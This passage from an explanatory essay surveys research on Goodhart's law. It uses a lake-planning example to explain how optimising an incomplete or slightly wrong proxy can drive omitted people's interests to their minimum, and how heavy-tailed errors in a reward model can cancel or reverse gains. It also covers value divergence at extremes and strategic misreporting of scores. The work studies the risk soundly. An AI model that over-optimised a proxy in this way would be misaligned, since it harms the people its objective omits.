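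*Causal* failure happens when the planner's own action breaks the link. Clean water may have raised both residents' scores in the past, because it attracted guests for Ben and improved the fishing for Chloe. If the planner now raises Ben's score by subsidising his rooms, the water gets no cleaner and Chloe gains nothing. Similarly, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything.

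*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. A hotel chain that knew the planner followed Ben's scores could offer him a share in a marina that would ruin Chloe's mornings. His score for the marina would rise, and the planner would build it.

### Why an omitted feature falls to its minimum

None of these mechanisms implies that Chloe ends up as badly off as possible. That kind of result requires competition for something scarce. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who asks a robot to improve the world but can describe only part of what matters. A state is a list of L numbers, one for each feature the person cares about. The robot's objective depends on only J of them, where J < L. Limited resources rule out some states, and each feature has a lowest possible value.

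Their first theorem states that if the robot's sequence of states converges to a final state, every feature missing from its objective has its lowest possible value in that state. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The robot's objective is continuous, and it rises whenever any feature it includes rises.
- The cost of a state is also continuous, and it rises with every feature, including those missing from the objective. Cutting any feature therefore frees some resources.
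- The robot keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest score that the resources allow.

Suppose the planner's objective covers Ben and Chloe but not Ana, and its final plan leaves Ana a small reed bed. The planner could raise its score by removing a strip of reeds and using the freed shore for another of Ben's moorings. It would lose nothing by doing this, because the reeds don't appear in its objective, so the original plan wasn't the best available. The same argument applies to every plan that leaves any reeds.

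In the model, all the features matter to a single person. But Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that one feature could be one person's well-being and another could be someone else's. On that reading, the theorem describes what happens to an agent whom the objective leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem using a system that recommends content to users. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer has the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The sum of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of measures.

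Suppose no feature can fall below 0. The best state sets each of the four features to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the first two ends up with each at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1. Advertisers might be delighted with this result, but people who relied on the community would have lost what they valued.

### When is the minimum bad overall?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that driving the missing features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", because some features may deserve no resources. To show that the planner does harm, they add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every level of true utility, the states that reach at least that level and stay within the resource limit must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Roughly, any large enough change to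 the world leads to a state that is undesirable or exceeds the resource limit.

They prove in their second theorem that proxy optimisation can lower true utility without limit if and only if this condition holds. If some missing feature can fall far enough, then for any incomplete objective of the kind described above, the planner eventually pushes true utility to or below any given level.

Neth tests this condition with a small example. True utility is x + y, both features have a minimum of 0, and the cost limit is

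2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but here x is how well Ben fares and y is how well Ana fares. They share limited resources, with 2^x + 2^y = 20, so each extra point of x or y takes twice as much as the one before. The total x + y is highest when 2^x = 2^y = 10, which gives each of them about 3.32 and a total of about 6.64. A planner that maximises only x cuts Ana to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19 and gives Ben about 4.25.

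Whether this is worse than before depends on the starting point. If both began at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both began at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish a planner that does harm overall from one that does some good. Neth concludes that the condition is too weak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows only that the total would fall if Ana's minimum were low enough. With a minimum of −10, for instance, Ben would still get only about 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7.

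Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any true utility function with a lower limit, and proxy failure surely doesn't require that things can get infinitely bad. Suppose we convert x + y into a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve that keeps the states in the same order. The best state is still the one where both fare equally well, and the planner still ends up in the corner where Ana has nothing, but Compactness no longer holds.

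Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, the planner can't end in the best state, because it drives all the missing features to their minimum. If Actual Balance holds, the planner ends in a worse state than the one it started from. In the example, Minimal Balance holds whether both people start at 2 or both start at 3. Actual Balance holds if they start at 3 but not if they start at 2.

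These conditions require less of the true utility function than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states compare with the present one, so a purely ordinal combined ranking can satisfy either condition. But somebody still has to supply that ranking, and Neth assumes that there is a correct way to trade off the features, including any comparisons between people.

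Ana can tell that she is worse off without such a ranking, because she fell from 3 to 0 in one case and from 2 to 0 in the other. We need Neth's conditions only to judge whether the change is bad overall.

### Features as bargainers

To support Minimal Balance, Neth imagines the features as agents bargaining over fixed resources. True utility represents the best bargain for all of them, while the proxy represents the best bargain for only some. The features missing from the proxy are like unrepresented agents, and Minimal Balance is the claim that the best bargain for everyone would give at least one of them something. Neth finds this plausible and notes that it fits John Nash's theory of bargaining.

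Neth offers the comparison as a heuristic, but it applies literally when the features are people's well-being. It supports Minimal Balance best when true utility represents a fair bargain, which a sum of scores may not. In the lake example, maximising the full sum protects the lake and leaves Ben with 0, so Minimal Balance fails when the planner leaves Ben out. A defender of the sum would have to accept that leaving him out did no harm. Anyone who thinks an acceptable solution must give Ben something already objects to the sum itself, whether or not the planner includes him.

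### What can protect an omitted agent?

The theorem about missing features assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for something else. Shared interests can break this assumption. Suppose the council divides ten units of money between sewage treatment and hotel beds. Nobody wants to visit a filthy lake, so the number of guests is proportional to treatment spending multiplied by bed spending. A planner that counts only Ben's guests spends 5 units on each, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product.

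Ana cares only about clean water and isn't included in the objective, but she still gets 5 units of treatment instead of none. The planner would increase treatment if it started at 2 units, because it needs cleaner water to attract guests, and would reduce it if it started at 8, to free up resources for beds. Ana's and Ben's interests align up to 5 units and conflict beyond that.

This protection is only a side effect of Ben's business. If the hotel builds a swimming pool and guests stop caring about the lake, the planner puts all the money into beds and Ana's treatment falls to 0. A harder search makes this more likely, because considering more plans gives the planner more chances to find a way to attract guests without cleaning the water.

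Limited optimisation can also help. The theorem describes where the planner ends up, not how fast it gets there. Neth accepts that a proxy may improve outcomes for a while, and considers stopping the planner or changing the proxy once they start to get worse. But Ana may start losing before anyone notices a fall in the total.

### Small errors in the weights

An agent the planner's objective includes can fare as badly as one it leaves out. In another of Neth's examples, there are 5 units to share and true utility is x + 2y. The planner gives all 5 units to y, whether or not its objective includes x. If x is Ana's share and y is Ben's, Ana gets nothing even when the objective counts her at half of Ben's weight.

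A much smaller difference in weight can have the same effect. Suppose the planner divides 100 units of shore between Ana, with a weight of 0.51, and Ben, with a weight of 0.49. Suppose also that their evaluations are *linear*, meaning each extra unit is worth as much to them as the one before. Moving a unit from Ben to Ana then adds 0.51 to the combined objective and subtracts 0.49. Every such move is a net gain of 0.02, so the planner gives Ana all 100 units.

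People usually care less about the hundredth unit of something than about the first. Suppose each resident values a share at its square root. The planner now maximises

0.51√x + 0.49√(100 − x),

where x is Ana's share. At the maximum, the ratio of their shares equals the square of the ratio of their weights, (0.51/0.49)², or about 1.08. Ana gets about 52 units and Ben about 48. If their evaluations are logarithmic, which means returns diminish even faster, the shares match the weights exactly.

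| Weights (Ana, Ben) | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 100, 0 | 52, 48 | 51, 49 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 100, 0 | 69, 31 | 60, 40 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 100, 0 | 99, 1 | 90, 10 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

Diminishing returns therefore protect Ben from a small error in the weights but not a large one, and they don't help him if the planner leaves him out. They also protect him only if the planner's objective includes the diminishing returns. If Ben's real evaluation follows the square root but the planner treats it as linear, he still gets nothing.

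The combined objective is a poor measure of how much harm a wrong weight does. Suppose the correct weights are the reverse of those the planner used, with 0.49 for Ana and 0.51 for Ben. With linear evaluations and the correct weights, giving everything to Ben scores 51 and giving everything to Ana scores 49. Choosing Ana lowers the combined score by only 4 percent but leaves Ben with none of the shore.

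### Can an all-or-nothing plan be right?

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues that such extreme results aren't always a mistake. In the main example, a robot can move left or right along a row of squares. One reward function rewards each turn the robot spends in the left-hand square, and another rewards each turn in the right-hand square. The robot thinks the first function is slightly more likely to be correct, so it goes left and stays there forever.

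Suppose nobody yet knows which function the robot will find more likely, and the chances are equal. Although this policy looks unfair to somebody who cares only about the right-hand square, they would still prefer it to one that moves back and forth, because the robot earns nothing while it crosses the middle. Both sides can therefore accept the policy in advance, even though one will regret it later.

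The weights for Armstrong's robot are the probabilities that each reward function is correct. For Ana and Ben, weights represent claims on the shore, and both claims may be genuine. The argument can still apply to them if each is equally likely to receive the higher weight, but it fails if the planner regularly undervalues the same person. Armstrong makes a similar point about ideal reward functions, which may be complicated, so a learning system that favours simple ones would assign them lower probabilities. By analogy, a resident whose wishes are hard to describe might lose every time, and would have no reason to accept the policy in advance.

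Armstrong makes each further turn in a square slightly less valuable, and gives the robot a discount rate so that it can't keep postponing one of its goals forever. Even mildly diminishing returns change the robot's best policy to one that visits both squares infinitely often. On this account, our values also have diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship wouldn't make up for having no fun. Armstrong attributes part of the fear of Goodhart's law to our knowing this while writing objectives that leave it out.

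Armstrong also warns that a planner puts its effort into whatever is easiest to optimise. If a metre of shore gives Ben three points and Ana one, a planner with linear objectives and equal weights gives Ben the whole shore. Rescaling the reward functions can stop such differences from deciding the result. But Armstrong admits that every standard method of rescaling introduces its own distortions, and a common scale can go badly wrong for the lake, as the motorway nobody wanted showed.

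How much a change in the weights affects the chosen plan depends on the shape of the Pareto boundary, which consists of all the Pareto-optimal plans. With linear evaluations and 100 units to share, the boundary is a straight line, and a tiny change in the weights can move the chosen plan from one end to the other. With square-root evaluations, the boundary is a quarter of a circle, and the same change moves the plan only slightly.

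A good compromise can have a similar effect even when the planner has only a few states to choose from. Suppose an improved version of mixed use scored 7 with all three residents. It would win under equal weights with 21 points, and still win if the planner increased any one resident's weight by half. The planner would have to make a larger mistake before anyone got their worst state. But no such compromise exists if one agent's gain is another's loss. Armstrong gives a case in which the best policy under uncertainty actively lowers the score on the less likely reward function.

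### How much information does a safe objective need?

Besides an agent's weight, a planner needs to know which outcomes that agent considers good. Marklund and colleagues ask how much of this information an objective must contain to be safe. As before, r* is their single designer's true reward function.

They define a catastrophe as any expected result below a safety threshold, which lies between two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of r*. Their example is an untrained robot, which would probably fall over. The second is the expected result of maximising the best reward function that contains no information about the environment or r*. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, with far worse results than falling over.

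Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about r* that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ b).

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is the result of maximising an uninformed reward function plus half its standard deviation. The number p is the highest *attainability* of any outcome, meaning the probability that a capable planner aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between t and b in bits:

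D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte. If the limit is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 500 gigabytes.

A simplified version of their proof shows why the bound grows so quickly. All the outcomes are divided at random among a million boxes, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so a safe proxy must rank a good outcome highest in most of the boxes. In this model, information about one box reveals nothing about the others, so the designer has to supply information for all of them.

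For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case most can't be reached. These figures are rough illustrations, and the theorem doesn't determine how large the numbers are in any real case.

The result also relies on two strong independence assumptions. The first is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so learning that Chloe likes a lake with ninety herons would reveal nothing about whether she likes one with ninety-one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The second is that r* is independent of what the planner can attain, which may also be wrong, since people often learn to want things within their reach.

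Theorem 2 relaxes the first assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. It assumes that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and that the rewards of different cells are independent. For example, all the lakes with roughly ninety herons could form one cell. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest attainability of any cell. A planner can reach a cell by reaching any outcome in it, so p may be larger and the proxy may need less information.

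Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, and consider the extreme case in which either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. If each policy also leads to one outcome with certainty, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and p doesn't change.

At the opposite extreme, each outcome's attainability is independent of the others'. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. There is then about a 63 percent chance that at least one is attainable. If this is the highest attainability of any cell and D is still 4 bits, the minimum falls from 4 million bits to just over 6 bits. The strength of the result therefore depends on how well the planner can generalise from one outcome to another, and on whether similar outcomes tend to become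 unattainable together.

Their theorems cover one designer, but we can extend the reasoning to the residents. Suppose a safe objective must keep each resident above a threshold by their own evaluation, and that the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold for each. If the three evaluations are independent, the minimum amounts of information add up, so an objective for three people needs about three times as much information as an objective for one. If the evaluations are identical, it needs no more than an objective for one person.

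This extension also suggests another way omission can hurt Ana. If her evaluation is unrelated to Ben's and Chloe's, an objective built only from theirs is, for her, an uninformed reward function. The planner may bring about a state she finds terrible because the objective gives it no reason to avoid one, even though, unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it isn't competing with her. In practice, the residents' evaluations overlap. None of them wants a poisoned lake, so Ben's scores carry some information about what would be terrible for Ana, but much less about how many reeds she would like to keep.

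## Do small disagreements grow when optimisation is extreme?

Ana, Ben and Chloe all want a lake that isn't poisoned, and they may agree on most everyday council business, but a planner that follows Ana's scores could still do Ben and Chloe a lot of harm. The residents' favourite states differ, and a planner that searches hard enough will find states far more extreme than any the council has discussed. Some writers argue that people who agree on ordinary cases would want very different things from such a planner, and that each might hate what another chose.

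### Two concepts of happiness

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that two measures can rank most people similarly but diverge in the tails, the extreme ends of the distribution. For example, people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip.

Alexander thinks happiness is similar. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries come first for positive emotion, and African countries come first for how meaningful people find their lives. A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't determine which measure the word refers to, so two people can end up with slightly different concepts. In Alexander's example,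 one person ranks Finland above Costa Rica and the other ranks it below, but both think Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. If they agree on 99.9 percent of such questions, they may never notice the difference.

Alexander applies the same idea to morality. Under most moral views, stealing from the poor is wrong and charity is good, because people formed those views on the same familiar cases. With unlimited power, though, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer might fill it with people singing hymns. Alexander doubts that arm and grip strength are a good comparison, because somebody with very strong arms still has a good grip, while a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable. He instead compares moral views to lines on a railway map that share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the region.

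When the planner follows Ana's scores, Ben gets a very good state that isn't quite his favourite if their evaluations are like arm and grip strength, but he may get a terrible one if they are like the railway lines.

### What happens with normal scores?

Suppose Ana and Ben each score a million independently drawn states of the lake, and their scores are *jointly normal*, which means that each person's scores, and any weighted sum of the two, follow a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations from the average, Ana's score for her favourite state is about 4.86. Ben's expected score for that state is Ana's score multiplied by the correlation between their scores.

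| Correlation | Ben's expected score | States in a million that score higher with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.38 | about 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | about 7,500 |
| 0 | 0 | about 500,000 |

Ben would also score his own favourite at about 4.86, so at a correlation of 0.9 he loses about half a standard deviation. Even at 0.5, he still gets a state in his top one percent.

A wider search increases Ben's loss from the disagreement but still leaves him better off. With a thousand states and a correlation of 0.9, he would expect a score of 2.92 from Ana's favourite and 3.24 from his own, a loss of 0.32. With a million states, his loss rises to 0.49, but his expected score from Ana's favourite rises to 4.38.

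Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general version of this result. They use the earlier model of a measure M as a goal G plus noise, but write the noise as ξ and call it the discrepancy. Here M is Ana's score and G is Ben's. If G and ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ, then for a high threshold m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

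where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. A correlation of 0.9 between Ana and Ben makes a = 1, b = 0.2 and c = −0.1, so the fraction is 0.9, the same multiplier as before.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign* Goodhart. As the threshold rises, the correlation between M and G among the remaining states falls towards zero, but G keeps rising. Ana's ranking of her best states then barely predicts how Ben would rank them, although he likes all of them. This matches Alexander's example of arms and grips.

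### When the disagreement has a heavy tail

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is a power law, where doubling the size of a deviation always divides its probability by about the same number. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the discrepancy can determine whether further optimisation helps, does nothing or causes harm.

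We can see this by applying their set-up to Ana and Ben. Suppose Ben's scores for possible projects are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random project is worth 0.5 to him on average. Ana's score is Ben's score plus an independent discrepancy. The planner chooses at random among the projects that Ana scores above a threshold. The last three columns show Ben's expected score at three thresholds.

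| Discrepancy | Correlation of Ana's and Ben's scores | Above 1.1 | Above 2 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, mean 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power law, exponent 3.5, minimum 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The correlation over all projects is close to 0.9 in every row. With a normal discrepancy, Ben ends up with nearly the best possible score. With an exponential one, his score stops improving, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call *weak* Goodhart. With a power-law one, he loses almost everything he had gained from the planner's search. They call this *strong* Goodhart, where further optimisation harms the goal.

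For Ana to score a project above 10, the discrepancy must be above 9 if Ben scores the project at 1, and above 10 if he scores it at 0. Under the exponential curve, the smaller discrepancy is about 22,000 times as likely, so nearly all the selected projects are good for Ben. Under the power law, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so selecting for Ana's score hardly selects for Ben's.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule for heavy-tailed discrepancies. Under this rule, if the correlation is 0.9, choosing from less than about the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive, and choosing safely from the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. They derive the rule for very small discrepancies, and it is too strict for the power law in the table. Ben's expected score still peaks in that case, when the planner keeps roughly the top tenth of projects, but we can't work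 out where the peak is from the overall correlation.

A heavy-tailed discrepancy isn't enough to harm Ben if his own scores have an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the goal (here, Ben's scores) has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the extremes. When the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the measure eventually becomes a bad guide, though this can require very strong optimisation. In one of their simulations, optimisation became harmful only when the planner was selecting about one option in four million.

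*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for a wider class of distributions. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected utility of the selected options returns to the average for all options as optimisation increases. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without limit.

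### Disagreements that depend on the state

Independence is a strong assumption for two people's evaluations. Chloe and Ana may disagree most about the states that Chloe hates, which can leave Chloe below the average. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the discrepancy tends to be largest where the goal is close to zero, its minimum. As the planner raises the threshold m, the expected goal shrinks roughly like 1/m^(b−1), where b is the exponent of the discrepancy's power law. Multiplying the threshold by ten divides the expected goal by about a hundred when b = 3 and by about a thousand when b = 4, even though the larger exponent means a lighter tail. Which states people disagree about can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

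If the goal has no minimum, the harm can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal's value is lowest. Maximising the measure then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what it has already shown. The measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version for the goal scored 56,539. The simulation shows how a planner that changes people's tastes could create a heavy-tailed discrepancy, though they don't offer it as evidence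 that this happens in practice.

### Which assumption carries the argument?

A wider search can take away what Ben gained from an earlier one only if the disagreement grows faster than his own evaluation among the states that Ana scores highest. If the discrepancies are independent of Ben's scores, this happens when they have a heavier tail than his scores do. If they are dependent, it can happen when they are largest in the states that are worst for him. Both cases are possible even when Ana's and Ben's scores are highly correlated across familiar states.

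A disagreement that is small for every state can't do much harm. If Ana's and Ben's scores for each state differ by at most one point, Ben will score Ana's favourite at most two points below his own, however many states the planner searches. So slight disagreement is reassuring if it covers every possible state, but not if it covers only the states the residents have considered.

Limiting the search can also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies planners that draw a fixed number of options and pick the one with the highest score. It finds that this method avoids the severe form of the failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for some heavy-tailed scores. The result covers tails that shrink at least as fast as a stretched exponential, which excludes power laws.

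Marklund and colleagues prove a related theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a designer with very little information about the true reward can have a proxy that is better than no information, as long as the planner's capabilities are limited enough and some uninformed policies are better than others. Early success with Ana's scores is therefore weak evidence that a much more powerful planner could safely follow them.

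We know little about which kind of tail real disagreements have. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that learn from human judgements to score a chatbot's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The models were small, and the tests measured the scores rather than the errors in them. The tests also didn't directly measure how two people's evaluations differ.

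Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance which kind of tail applies, because nobody can write down the true goal. They regard harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their argument makes a heavy tail plausible but doesn't establish one. Not knowing which kind of tail applies isn't evidence that it is heavy, but it is a reason for caution if the worst outcomes would be irreversible.

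### Would other people's values ruin the future?

In the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers what the argument implies about other people. It starts from the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that human value is fragile. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Katja Grace objects that such examples involve rather special ways of being slightly wrong. Carlsmith looks for a more general argument and finds roughly this one:

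1. Two slightly different evaluations may correlate well among a limited set of states.
2. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger set, in which the correlation breaks down.
3. The best state by one evaluation is then worth no more on the other, in expectation, than a state picked at random.
4. If a random state is worth little on the second evaluation, extreme optimisation of the first has a poor result.

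The third step describes the same return to the average that Kwa and colleagues prove for independent heavy-tailed errors. The step would be false with normal scores and a correlation of 0.9. Carlsmith doesn't claim the argument is airtight, and says it needs a better account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

How bad a random state would be depends on what the planner can choose from. If the council is choosing among ordinary projects for the lake, the average project may be mediocre but harmless. If the planner can rearrange all the matter within reach, a random arrangement would almost certainly contain no lake and no residents. Somebody who cares only about preventing suffering would find that arrangement less bad, since it would probably contain no suffering.

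Nothing in the four steps is specific to AI. People share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to escape the argument. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of perfect experiences inside machines, which Yudkowsky thinks would be nearly worthless. Two classical utilitarians might both want to fill the universe with pleasure but disagree about which kind is best. Many people also mainly want good things for themselves and their families, so their goals conflict even without subtle differences in principle.

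If we extend the argument, it implies that none of us should trust anyone else with unlimited power, just as we wouldn't trust an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It even applies to our future selves, since reading a book might change our values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt the second step for at least some small differences in values, perhaps including some between people and AI systems.

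### Reflection, saturation and care

One objection is that people's values would converge if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Even if reflection brought Ana and Ben much closer together, any small difference that remained would be enough for the argument to apply. The objection therefore requires either complete convergence or a reason to think that the remaining difference stays small in extreme states.

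Another reply is that people's wants may saturate. If Ana can get everything she wants from a tenth of the shore, Ben might have the rest. But saturation only makes her indifferent to what happens to the other nine tenths, which doesn't make her planner give them to Ben. Carlsmith also asks whether designers could give AI systems values that saturate, if saturation solves the problem between people.

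The most promising reply is that people's values may include care for what others want. If Ana's evaluation includes a term for how well Ben does by his own evaluation, a harder search for states she rates highly also gives weight to how he rates them. Because the term refers directly to his evaluation, it still applies in unfamiliar states, where a correlation between their evaluations might break down.

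Ana's care for Ben protects him only if it takes the right form. If she gives his evaluation only a tenth of the weight of her own interests, he gets nothing from the earlier division of 100 units of shore when evaluations are linear, and about one unit when they follow the square root. One unit could be plenty if his needs saturate early, so care and saturation protect him better together than separately. Ana also has to care about Ben's actual evaluation, because her own idea of what is good for him is another proxy and may fail in the usual ways.

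Some readers of Carlsmith's essay thought that everyday cooperation counts against the argument. Population growth adds people whose values differ from ours, yet it can make us better off through trade and new technology. The baker, for example, sells us bread out of self-interest. If adding people with different values isn't generally bad for us, an argument that implies every difference in values is dangerous must contain a mistake.

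Others replied that everyday life is where people's interests overlap. Almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care somewhat about others and follow norms even when nobody is watching. These critics argued that success in ordinary life is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one person could rearrange the universe. The first group answered that people's values also conflict in ordinary politics, so the issue isn't confined to extremes.

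Bakers need customers and have to obey the law, but a planner with unlimited power would not need anyone's business. Everyday cooperation is therefore good evidence about how agents treat each other when they depend on one another, but weak evidence about how Ben would fare if Ana's planner no longer needed him. It does show that people with different values can live together without harm when none of them has such power.

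### Does agreement today predict agreement later?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy, and many moral disputes are really disputes about facts. The essay gives several reasons why this is weak evidence that people will agree later.

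Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Somebody who thinks only pleasure matters and somebody who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases, as a means to their different ends. Once the diseases are gone, the first may want to turn people's lives into undifferentiated bliss, with few preferences left to satisfy, and the second may think this makes those lives worse.

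People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against the practice after heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. If pressure can produce agreement, the agreement may not last once the pressure has gone.

Most people have not reflected on their values for very long, so their disagreements may grow as they reflect more. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. This assumes that reflection leads people to different values. Disagreements caused by factual errors or bad logic should shrink as those errors are corrected, and Forethought expects advanced AI to correct many of them. But people might choose AI advisers that never question their basic values, or they might ignore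 advice they dislike.

The history of moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. Modern people approve of the trend towards modern values partly because those values shaped them. Some progress also came from groups protesting against their own mistreatment, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If realism is true, people are more likely to come to share the same moral beliefs, because there would be facts to discover. But the truth might seem alien to most people and require them to do things they don't want to do. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning unwelcome truths, and if it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it.

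If moral realism is false, morality may demand less of people beyond what they already want, but there is no independent truth for their views to converge on. Suppose Ana and Ben both become classical utilitarians. They still have to decide which experiences are best, and which brains or computers produce the most of them from a given amount of resources. The essay calls such choices "free parameters". Reflection involves them too, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to a theory's simplicity. Removing factual errors and contradictions would still leave many consistent answers.

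The essay's pessimism about convergence also depends on its authors' earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If that is wrong, Ana and Ben could disagree about the best kind of pleasure and each still think the other's ideal future is nearly as good as their own. Differences between people's moral views matter only if they lead one person to rate another's ideal future badly, so the argument again depends on how people evaluate extreme futures.

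## What happens when agents act strategically or plan for themselves?

Even if people's values eventually converge, a planner has to find out what they are now, and the obvious way is to ask. When we took the plain sum of the scores for the lake, we assumed that Ana, Ben and Chloe had reported them honestly, but they may have reasons not to. They can also act on their own plans without waiting for the council. The result may then be worse, by each person's own evaluation, than if all three had acted differently.

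### When scores decide the outcome

With honest scores, the protected lake beats mixed use by 18 points to 17. Ben's honest scores are 0 for the protected lake and 5 for mixed use. If he reports 10 for mixed use instead, its total rises to 22 and the council chooses it. Ben gains 5 points by his own evaluation, but the town gets a state with an honest total of 17 instead of 18.

Ana prefers the protected lake to mixed use by 10 to 7. If she expects Ben to exaggerate, she can report 0 for mixed use. Its total then drops to 15, and the protected lake wins again. But Ben can prepare for this by reporting 10 for the fish farm as well, since he scores it at 3 and prefers it to the protected lake. The fish farm then gets 10 points each from Ben and Chloe and wins with 20, even though it has the lowest honest total, 13, and Ana scores it at 0. Ana would have done better to report honestly, because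 mixed use would then have won with 22.

Each resident's best report depends on what the others will report, so Ben's number reflects his guesses about Ana as well as his opinion of mixed use. A planner who sees his 10 can't tell whether he loves mixed use or only wants to stop the council from choosing the protected lake. The scores were a fair measure of the residents' evaluations until the council started using them to choose a state, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes. The scale from 0 to 10 at least limits how much residents can exaggerate.

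### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Some other rule might remove the temptation to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard, who also proved the theorem about oligarchies, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that the prospects are poor. Their theorem covers rules that take one ranking from each person and pick a single state without using chance. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

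- It can pick at least three different states.
- It works whatever rankings people have.
- Nobody can ever get a state they prefer by reporting a false ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person who always gets their favourite among the states the rule can pick.

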